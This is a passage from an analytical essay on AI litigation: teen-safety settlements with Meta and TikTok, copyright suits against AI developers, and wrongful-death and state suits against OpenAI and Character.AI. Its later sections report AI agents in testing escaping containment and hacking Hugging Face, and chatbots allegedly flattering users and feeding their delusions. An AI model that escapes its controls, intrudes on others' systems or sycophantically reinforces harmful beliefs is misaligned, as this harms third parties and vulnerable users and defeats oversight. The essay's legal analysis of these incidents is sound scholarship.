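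Some of the wording in TikTok's agreement with Alabama is identical to Meta's, but Keller considers TikTok's commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's. Alabama also signed the Meta settlement, so any weaker terms it gave TikTok might let Meta ask for the same terms there. TikTok also copied Meta's use of a conditional payment. By Keller's reading, Alabama receives $116.2 million at first, and its total rises to $300 million if enough other states settle. Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* that 40 other attorneys general must settle within a set period. Alabama now has a financial interest in persuading other states to accept TikTok's terms, while the Meta agreement rewards it for getting TikTok to accept Meta's.

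Snap and YouTube have settled with individual users, but those settlements don't meet the condition. On 2 November, Snap joined Meta, TikTok and YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, in settling a suit by two teenagers who said that social media had damaged their mental health, CBS News reported in *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. Snap was the last of the four to settle. Industry-wide adoption was therefore still a long way off in November, and the two-hour limit remained in force.

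### The endless feed

Under the settlement, Instagram can still show teenagers an endless feed. King considers infinite scroll one of the problems the settlement doesn't fix, and says Meta built its products for engagement and profit rather than for health. The personalized algorithm also remains the default. Teenagers have to turn it off themselves, and those who use the app most compulsively are probably the least likely to do so. EPIC adds that the settlement doesn't address the data practices behind these features.

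Section 230 alone doesn't explain why infinite scroll survived. The judge had ruled in 2023 that the law barred users from suing over it, but she had said the same about the lack of time limits and overnight blocks, and the settlement includes both. A company can agree to things that a court might have no power to impose on it.

A better explanation may be that a time limit would cost Meta less than ending infinite scroll. The limit ends a teenager's session after two hours but leaves the product unchanged until then, and it doesn't affect adults. Ending infinite scroll would make every minute of use less absorbing. Meta had also introduced automatic protections for teenagers in 2024, so default limits extended something it already did. The negotiations were private, so it isn't known whether the states asked for an end to infinite scroll and gave it up for something else. The states had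 plenty of lawyers and technical experts and had already started a trial, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason they didn't get it.

### Objections from opposite directions

Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, says the settlement depends too much on parental controls instead of changing the features that keep children online. This is a fair criticism of the supervision tools, which help only families that use them. It applies less to the time limits and overnight block, which protect children even if their parents do nothing. But they fail if parents lift them whenever a child complains, and the auditor's data should show how common that is.

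The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the settlement restricts users too much. EFF (2026) objects that everyone, including adults, will have to have their age estimated, which threatens their rights. Teenagers can change most restrictions only through their parents, who also learn a great deal about whom their children talk to and what they do online. That could be dangerous for a gay teenager with hostile parents. EFF also reads the agreement as letting attorneys general enforce Meta's own restrictions on content, which would give state officials a say over what teenagers may read.

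The limits would be hard to enforce without age checks, because a 15-year-old could claim to be 30. They depend less on parents' access to information, since a parent could extend the daily limit without seeing a list of the child's contacts.

Keller objects to the way governments obtained these rules. The First Amendment's protection of free speech blocks many of the social media laws that state legislators have proposed. A settlement can impose the same rules because the company consents, but the users whose access to speech it limits have no part in the talks. Court approval was a weak safeguard here. A judge has to find a consent judgment fair, reasonable and consistent with the law, but both sides asked Gonzalez Rogers to approve this one and nobody argued against it. She entered the judgment on the day they filed it, according to PPC Land. The FTC at least seeks public comment on its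 consent orders before making them final.

The attorneys general reply that they got protections nobody else had secured. South Carolina's office says the changes go further than anything a court had ordered. South Dakota's attorney general, Marty Jackley, told The Dakota Scout that the federal government should have dealt with the problem. Congress had passed no comparable limits, but other legislatures had written stricter ones into law. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms since December 2025. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that set a default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, half the limit Meta accepted. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, sued to block the law under the First Amendment.

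## What AI cases in court are about, and the copyright suits

The suits behind the Meta settlement were about features that might hurt teenagers, but few federal rulings on AI are mainly about harmful conduct such as negligence. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) classified 559 federal court opinions involving AI, and only 38 were in that category.

### What 559 federal opinions were about

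In April 2026, the researchers searched GovInfo, the federal government's public archive, and found 727 opinions that used "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in their first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The team worked out its categories by reading five batches of ten opinions together, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 classify the rest. When two people checked 50 of the classifications, agreement on the topic, corrected for chance, was 0.86 out of 1.

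| Subject | Opinions | Example of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI used in legal work | 217 | A woman suing United Airlines used AI to write her court filings |
| Intellectual property | 135 | A company accused a competitor of copying its patented AI dashboard camera |
| Consumer protection | 86 | A business made false claims about using AI to pick profitable products |
| Data protection | 43 | A dating app allegedly scanned users' faces without their consent |
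| Harmful conduct | 38 | A railroad allegedly relied on AI track monitoring instead of fences |
| Justice and equity | 22 | Hiring software allegedly disadvantaged applicants over 40 |
| Anti-competition | 18 | Meta allegedly used AI to strengthen a monopoly |

The largest group of opinions involves AI only because someone used it to prepare a case. Of the other 342 opinions, 39% concern intellectual property and 11% concern harmful conduct. The 38 opinions on harmful conduct include disputes in which nobody was hurt, such as one where a company called VoterLabs complained that a consulting firm had used its AI service without paying.

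Much of the intellectual property group consists of businesses suing each other. In 96 of the 135 opinions, the plaintiff owned an AI system and sued another owner or a user. In only 29 was the plaintiff a person or company whose work had gone into someone else's model. In the data protection and harmful conduct groups, most plaintiffs were people affected by a system who sued the company that built or used it.

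Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 of the 342 federal court opinions, including 37 class actions, compared with 138 for corporations. They relied most often on consumer protection and privacy statutes, and less than a quarter of their cases involved harmful conduct. The researchers started from a list of AI policy problems by the law professor Ryan Calo, but dropped its "safety and certification" heading because they found no litigation that fit it.

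### AI incidents with no counterpart in court

Yu and colleagues then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI causing harm or nearly doing so. Failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 261 incidents, or 26% of the total, and had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Another 84 incidents involved disinformation, surveillance or influence on a large scale, and also had no counterpart. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15% of incidents but only 6% of the 342 opinions. Intellectual property made up a larger share of the opinions than of the incidents, and the closest category in the database had only two incidents.

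Part of this gap comes from the labels. The database sorts incidents by what went wrong, while courts sort disputes by which legal duty the defendant broke. Ruiz's overdose would be a system failure in the database and negligence in court, so some of the 261 incidents may have reached court even without a matching legal category. The database also isn't limited to events that could lead to a suit in a US federal court. A better test would be to check, for each of the 261 incidents, whether anyone sued, went to arbitration or accepted a settlement.

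Yu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap that would remain. Negligence law generally requires an actual injury, so people can't sue over a near miss. Other claims fail for lack of standing or go to arbitration. Some discrimination claims require proof of intent, which is hard to find in an opaque algorithm. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit over Facebook recommending content linked to terrorist attacks, so the judges did not decide whether the algorithm had contributed to the harm. Plaintiffs therefore tend to sue over how a company collected data or advertised its product, where a statute provides a clear duty or fixed damages.

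These barriers are plausible, but the study doesn't count how many cases each one ended. A judge who dismisses a suit for lack of standing or because of Section 230 usually writes an opinion, which would be in the sample. So the barriers better explain why judges seldom rule on whether an AI system caused harm than why whole categories of incident are missing. Those are more likely to be missing because nobody sued, the parties settled or the case was in a state court. Most of the barriers would also stop a rich plaintiff. Arbitration is different because companies write the arbitration clauses themselves, as Galanter expected repeat players to do.

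Counting only federal opinions makes intellectual property look more dominant than it is. Copyright and patent suits have to go to federal court, but most injury claims arise under state law, and many stay in state courts. The search would also miss an opinion that called a system an "algorithm" and used neither search term. Because the study counts opinions, a long case with several written rulings can count more than once, and a case that settles early isn't counted.

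Intellectual property makes up a smaller share of cases in a broader count. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) analyzed 500 AI cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions, including rulings by administrative bodies. Of these, 56 (11%) concerned intellectual property, compared with 24% of the 559 federal opinions. The largest group, 92 cases, was again about lawyers and judges using AI, and another 49 concerned governments' use of AI in areas such as immigration and benefits.

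### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The copyright suits are probably the best-funded claims against AI developers. The plaintiffs include large publishers and newspapers, and statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. If unequal resources were the main obstacle to useful rules, these suits should have produced some.

Most of the copyright suits depend on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use that does something new with a work, which courts call transformative, is more likely to count as fair.

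*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) concerned books that Anthropic had collected to train its Claude models. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded over seven million copies from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Three authors sued in August 2024, and Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on fair use ten months later.

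Alsup treated the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses. Training was fair use because the models learned from the books to write something different, much as a person reads before writing. Scanning a purchased book was also fair use, since the digital copy replaced the paper one and stayed inside the company. But Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, some of which it kept after deciding never to train on them. The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if they had.

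He then let the authors represent a class of copyright owners, and a trial on damages was due in December 2025. Anthropic complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle rather than risk more than $1 trillion in statutory damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. That figure presumably applies the $150,000 maximum to all seven million copies. The class ended up covering 482,460 books, mainly because it was limited to works registered with the Copyright Office. Statutory damages for that many books would range from $362 million to about $72 billion.

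The parties reached a deal in August 2025. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion in four installments, or roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. It must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them within 30 days of the final judgment, and confirm this in writing. It can keep the scanned books. The agreement ends claims over Anthropic's past use of the listed books, but it isn't a license for future training and doesn't cover claims over what Claude writes. Anthropic stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on the two pirate libraries covered by the deal, and the agreement doesn't require it to retrain any.

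Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that she rejected objections to the settlement's size and awarded the lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested. Owners had claimed payment for about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

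The settlement left in place the half of the ruling that favored Anthropic, which held that training is fair use. If the case had gone to judgment, the authors could have appealed that holding. In 2026, Anthropic's deputy general counsel told Reuters that it "remains the law today". That overstates the authority of a trial judge's ruling, but Galanter expected repeat players to pay for this kind of result. Still, the payment was enormous, and the threat of statutory damages seems to explain the deal better than concern about precedent does.

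### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a suit by 13 authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. He also found the use highly transformative. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks copyright suits against AI companies, explains that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but had no evidence of it. Alsup had rejected the theory of market dilution, which holds that a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing books, but Chhabria thought it could succeed with better evidence. Meta's win may therefore reflect how the authors argued their case more than whether training is lawful.

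In June 2026, the authors asked for permission to take the question to an appeals court, pointing out that judges had already reached different conclusions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Claims that Meta pirated books continue in *Kadrey* and several related suits. In October a magistrate judge ordered Meta to identify everyone who decided to download two pirate libraries or to do so by torrent, a form of file sharing. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

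The first book-piracy trial against Meta, brought by Entrepreneur Media, is set for 3 May 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that if Entrepreneur Media settles, the next plaintiff takes the date. Meta can still settle with each plaintiff in turn, but this arrangement makes a verdict harder to avoid, and judges in other mass litigation could copy it.

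### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 about a dozen similar cases, including one from the Authors Guild, went into multidistrict litigation before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to rule on fair use without a trial. Stein had not ruled as of 11 November.

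The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If they won and every work qualified for statutory damages, they would be owed at least $8.1 billion.

Unlike the authors in *Bartz*, the news publishers are also suing over what the product shows its users. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI replied that its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats. At that rate, a billion chats would contain about 1,200. Whether that is a lot depends on whether the judge cares more about the total or the typical chat.

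Outsiders filed 56 briefs, including one from the federal government, which argued that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two sides, saying that training is likely to be fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers is not. Such a ruling would let developers keep their models but require them to redesign that one feature or license the content it reproduces.

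### What developers learned from the rulings

In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), Lena Kempe, a lawyer who advises technology companies, concluded from the 2025 decisions that developers should train on licensed or otherwise "clean" data and avoid pirate libraries. The figures in *Bartz* support that advice. If a used copy cost $10, Anthropic could have bought one of each of the 482,460 books for less than $5 million. It agreed to pay about 300 times that.

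Anthropic started to change its practice before anyone had won a case. According to Alsup's ruling, it became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and in February 2024, six months before the authors sued, it hired a former Google executive to find books by other means. This is unusually direct evidence that expected liability can change a developer's conduct, but the effect was limited, because Anthropic kept the pirated files.

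The rule requires very little of a developer that can afford to buy books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* points out that the settlement doesn't affect Anthropic's ability to train on lawfully acquired works and doesn't set up a system for licensing them. An author whose novel Anthropic bought secondhand gets nothing from the sale. OpenAI signed its licenses with News Corp, Condé Nast and other publishers before the 2025 rulings, so those deals can't be a response to the rulings, though Kempe mentions them as a sign that developers are moving toward paying.

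A rule about where the books come from isn't relevant to safety, and neither is a license fee. Well-funded plaintiffs with skilled lawyers got what copyright law offers, which is payment for copying and sometimes an order to stop.

### Whether delay protects the industry

Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that courts are too slow to govern AI even when the plaintiffs are strong. Many of the open legal questions could reasonably go either way. While a case drags on, companies and their customers come to depend on the practice it challenges. By the time a judge has to decide, a ruling against the industry could damage the whole economy. Few judges would use their discretion to do that, so delay favors whatever companies were already doing.

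His main example is the *Times* case. In the first months of 2026, its docket went from entry 1,082, a request for logs from Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, an argument about an expert's deposition. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. The docket had over 1,300 entries by May and over 2,200 by late October. The *Times* can afford years of litigation, but it hasn't been able to get a quick answer.

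*Bartz* looks like a counterexample, because the authors got a ruling within ten months and a $1.5 billion settlement within about a year. Wilf-Townsend replies that Alsup found liability only for piracy, which let him avoid ruling against training itself. The reply is fair, because Anthropic could give up pirated books and carry on, whereas a ruling against training would have threatened the way every large developer builds its models.

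But the same outcome would follow if fair use were the better legal argument, as Wilf-Townsend hopes courts will find. Alsup reached it quickly, so a long delay in the case wasn't necessary, although the industry was already large by then and Anthropic alone was earning over $1 billion a year. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, also decided in 2025, a judge ruled against a small company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Judges could be tougher on defendants the economy can do without, or the fair use defense could be weaker when a company copies a competitor's work to build a direct substitute. Researchers would need rulings on similar conduct by large and small developers to separate these explanations. If Stein rules that OpenAI's training was unlawful, Wilf-Townsend's prediction will have failed in the case where the pressure on a judge is probably greatest.

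Delay helped Anthropic in a simpler way, by giving its revenue time to grow. Its annualized revenue was about $4 billion in mid-2025, shortly before it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, so the settlement equaled more than a third of a year's revenue. By the end of March 2026 it equaled less than a tenth, and most of the money wasn't yet due. If a fast-growing company can put off paying a penalty for long enough, the penalty becomes small relative to its revenue, even if judges don't hesitate to rule against it.

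Slow courts can also lead to less use of AI. Wilf-Townsend points out that companies may keep AI out of health care because they can't tell who would be liable for its mistakes. A hospital that delayed buying a dosing agent for this reason might spare a patient like Ruiz an overdose, or deny patients a tool that makes fewer errors than the hospital's staff.

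## Suits over injuries from chatbots and AI agents

Families who blame a chatbot for a death rely mostly on negligence and product liability, because they have no statute like the one authors and publishers sued under, which sets a range of damages for each copied work. The best-known of the families' suits began in October 2024, and by the end of 2026 ten state governments had also sued OpenAI.

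### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been a heavy user of Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, and his mother alleged that he became emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to Dawn. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back and paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology.

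Judge Anne Conway ruled on the motion to dismiss in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for product liability claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not for those about the ideas expressed in its conversations. Ruiz could use that distinction because the missing confirmation prompt is a defect regardless of what her agent wrote to her. The distinction is much harder to apply to emotional dependence, which a chatbot encourages largely through what it writes.

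The company also argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output is speech. The company could have raised the point again after discovery. Section 230 is probably a weaker defense here than in the social media cases, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

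The court kept Google and the founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, considers the ruling on the founders especially notable. Google's presence may matter more for deterrence. Unlike a start-up, Google is unlikely to run out of money before it pays, and it now has a reason to check the safety of the companies whose technology it licenses.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported for CNN. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms, so other developers can't copy any changes the settlement requires to the app, and parents can't check them. Conway's order is the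 only law left from the case, and other judges don't have to follow it.

Galanter would have predicted this, since the defendants had just lost on two open legal questions and settled all five cases at once. But few companies would want a jury to hear from the mother of a dead 14-year-old, even if they expected no other suits. The settlement amounts might show whether the companies paid extra to avoid a precedent, but those are secret too.

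### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide when a trusted person might have urged him to get help, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

They also allege that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint says the company used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI may have put the safeguard where it expected to be sued. It may also have had more innocent reasons, since copied text is easier to recognize than a person in distress, and cutting off someone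 who is suicidal could make things worse.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. They allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users (Fortune (2025)). The plaintiffs' lawyers then asked for one judge to handle the cases together.

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve suits, including the Raines', as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding no. 5431. Such coordination is California's counterpart to federal multidistrict litigation. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father and a bank suing in another case opposed it. They may have objected partly because of the delay, since the order halted motions in all twelve cases until a new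 judge took over, and the Raines' case was the oldest. OpenAI had separately asked for a pause, which the order made unnecessary.

Coordination also changes the odds of getting a useful ruling. Suppose every judge has an even chance of holding that ChatGPT is a product. If twelve judges decided independently, at least one would almost certainly do so, since the chance of all twelve refusing is about 0.02%. With a single judge the chance is 50%, and the ruling would apply to everyone in the proceeding. In return, the families can share the cost of discovery, which most of the early smokers' lawyers could not do. The order also designates one appellate district to review the cases, and a published decision from that court would bind every trial court in California. In their petition, the lawyers complained of "a paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots.

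OpenAI can still prevent such a decision by settling, but settling with one family would leave the other suits pending. The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family in the headline lost a 15-year-old son, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports their story. By that date, the proceeding had no verdict and no publicly reported trial date.

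A related federal case has produced only a procedural ruling. It concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI wanted the suit dismissed because the family was also suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

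### Harm to people who weren't using the chatbot

Other suits involve people who, like Soelberg's mother, were harmed by a ChatGPT user. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families of the dead and injured filed seven federal suits in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and didn't tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

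California's supreme court imposed a similar duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), holding that a therapist who knows a patient is dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But a therapist sees a few dozen patients, while OpenAI claimed 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If OpenAI had to report every user its detector flagged, and the detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000 each week, the police would receive 7,000 false reports a week. A duty limited to accounts that an employee had reviewed and found threatening would produce far fewer. Either duty would be a safety-relevant rule, because it would govern how the company monitors its system and responds to what it finds.

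In another case, a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Within days of the suit, a San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order may well have protected her, but it covers only his account and doesn't require OpenAI to look for other stalkers.

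### Florida and the eight states

Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI in June 2026. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* covers most of the ten counts.

| Counts | Claim | What Florida has to show, roughly |
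|---|---|---|
| I to IV | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, including in the handling of children's data | OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly |
| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care |
| VII and VIII | Strict product liability for design and for failure to warn | ChatGPT was defective, even if OpenAI was careful |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI made safety claims that it knew were false |
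| X | Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers public health or safety |

Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and an order to change its practices, according to PPC Land (2026). One of the changes would stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026)). The complaint disclaims any federal claim, presumably to keep the case in state court.

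On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, with shared outside counsel. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia, and failures to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to the collection of children's data, as the states suing Meta did.

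All eight complaints mention agents acting against their users' intentions, but only Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That count is unusual because it concerns what the company does before a product has users.

Nine state courts will now consider much the same claims and may reach different conclusions, which would give appellate judges more rulings to draw on than the single proceeding in San Francisco. But a multistate settlement could end all nine suits before any reaches an appeal. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

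### California's suit over the July break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its tests until days later.

A coalition of attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

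SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, so the state relied on older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, even if, as here, nobody was physically hurt.

The two claims could lead to different rules. If California proves only deception, OpenAI could comply by promising less about its safeguards, as companies do when they rewrite a privacy notice. If it proves that the testing itself is a nuisance, OpenAI would have to change how it tests. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. A California appeals court applied it in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids.

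Civil penalties also give lawyers a financial reason to focus more on the deception claim than on how OpenAI's agents escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a maximum of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents in testing over 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading safety claim, the maximum would be $5 billion.

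OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published, to stronger safeguards, and to a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. It is a weak defense that other labs have the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. But OpenAI's point does show a weakness in the remedy, because if every lab has trouble containing its agents, an order against OpenAI fixes the problem at only one of them.

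A better objection is that liability might discourage testing. According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. A developer that fears a lawsuit whenever a test goes wrong might run fewer tests and learn less about what its models can do. This is a good reason not to penalize a developer for switching off the filters, but a much weaker reason to excuse a poorly isolated test environment, since better isolation lets the developer run the same test more safely.

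The investigation has already brought out information about the incidents, only 27 of which OpenAI had publicly disclosed, according to the complaint. California also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, discovery should give the state a much better account of the other incidents.

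### Safety changes and what prompted them

Both OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products while these suits were under way.

| Date | Change | Suits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide hotline | Garcia sues | *The New York Times* reports on her son's death |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation |
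| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines had sued in August | The FTC demands information from seven companies about chatbots and children |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 | More families had sued in September | California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins to estimate users' ages in ChatGPT | Seven suits had followed in November | California's companion chatbot law takes effect |
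| August 2026 | OpenAI reports on the July break-in and its tighter test environments | California doesn't sue until November | Attorneys general demand answers |

Some of the suits in the table probably contributed to the changes that followed them, but their timing doesn't show which ones did. A single death can lead to a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation and a new bill within a few months, and a company may be responding to any of them or to the death itself. There are also so many suits that a change is likely to come soon after one by chance. The 33 coordinated cases average one every two weeks between the Raines' filing and December 2026, although several were filed in batches.

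OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress on the day the Raines sued. This is the closest match in time but one of the least informative, because OpenAI could hardly have developed new safeguards in a few hours and must have started the work earlier. The suit, or advance word of it, may only have determined when OpenAI announced them. The August 2026 changes came almost three months before California's suit, so they can't be a reaction to it. OpenAI could still have made them because it expected to be sued, but comparing dates wouldn't reveal that.

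Companies' own explanations are also weak evidence of whether lawsuits prompted safety changes. Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended chats for minors to news reports and questions from regulators, and didn't mention the families' suits. A defendant has legal reasons not to link a safety change to a lawsuit. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. But California has allowed it in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), and most of the suits against OpenAI are there.

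Internal documents would be better evidence, as they were in the case of Anthropic's pirated books. Without them, researchers could compare the features that plaintiffs criticized with similar features that nobody had sued over, or compare OpenAI and Character.AI with chatbot companies that faced the same press coverage but no suits. If the companies that weren't sued added age checks just as quickly, the suits probably weren't the main cause.

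### What the plaintiffs want changed

Most of the changes in the table protect vulnerable users, as would most of the orders the private plaintiffs want. Parental controls, age checks and a duty to interrupt conversations about self-harm are safety-relevant because they change a system's design or monitoring in ways meant to prevent deaths. Florida's proposed limit on collecting children's data is not safety-relevant, because it would not require ChatGPT to respond differently to a suicidal 12-year-old.

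Some of the private claims go beyond this group of users. The coordinated plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. A ruling for them on that point could lead to a duty to test models for sycophancy before release, which would also benefit adults with no known vulnerability. But the orders they ask for are vague. Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose case is in the proceeding, wants "reasonable safeguards for consumers across all AI products", according to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). An appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD for similar wording. Brooks also wants damages, and he can drop the request for safeguards if OpenAI offers him enough money.

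Requirements on containment come only from the states. If an agent escapes during a test and damages another company's servers, ChatGPT's users have no injury to sue over. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but it would have little reason to seek rules for OpenAI's other experiments. California asks for an order requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. To be enforceable, the order would have to specify something a judge can check, such as a ban on testing hacking ability on any machine with a route to the internet. A requirement of "adequate monitoring" would invite the same dispute as in LabMD.

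The families can't sue over an experiment that never affected them. That is probably a bigger reason than their budgets that they ask for age checks rather than containment. More money would help them with discovery and expert witnesses, but it wouldn't give them a claim over such an experiment.

### The restructuring agreement of 2025
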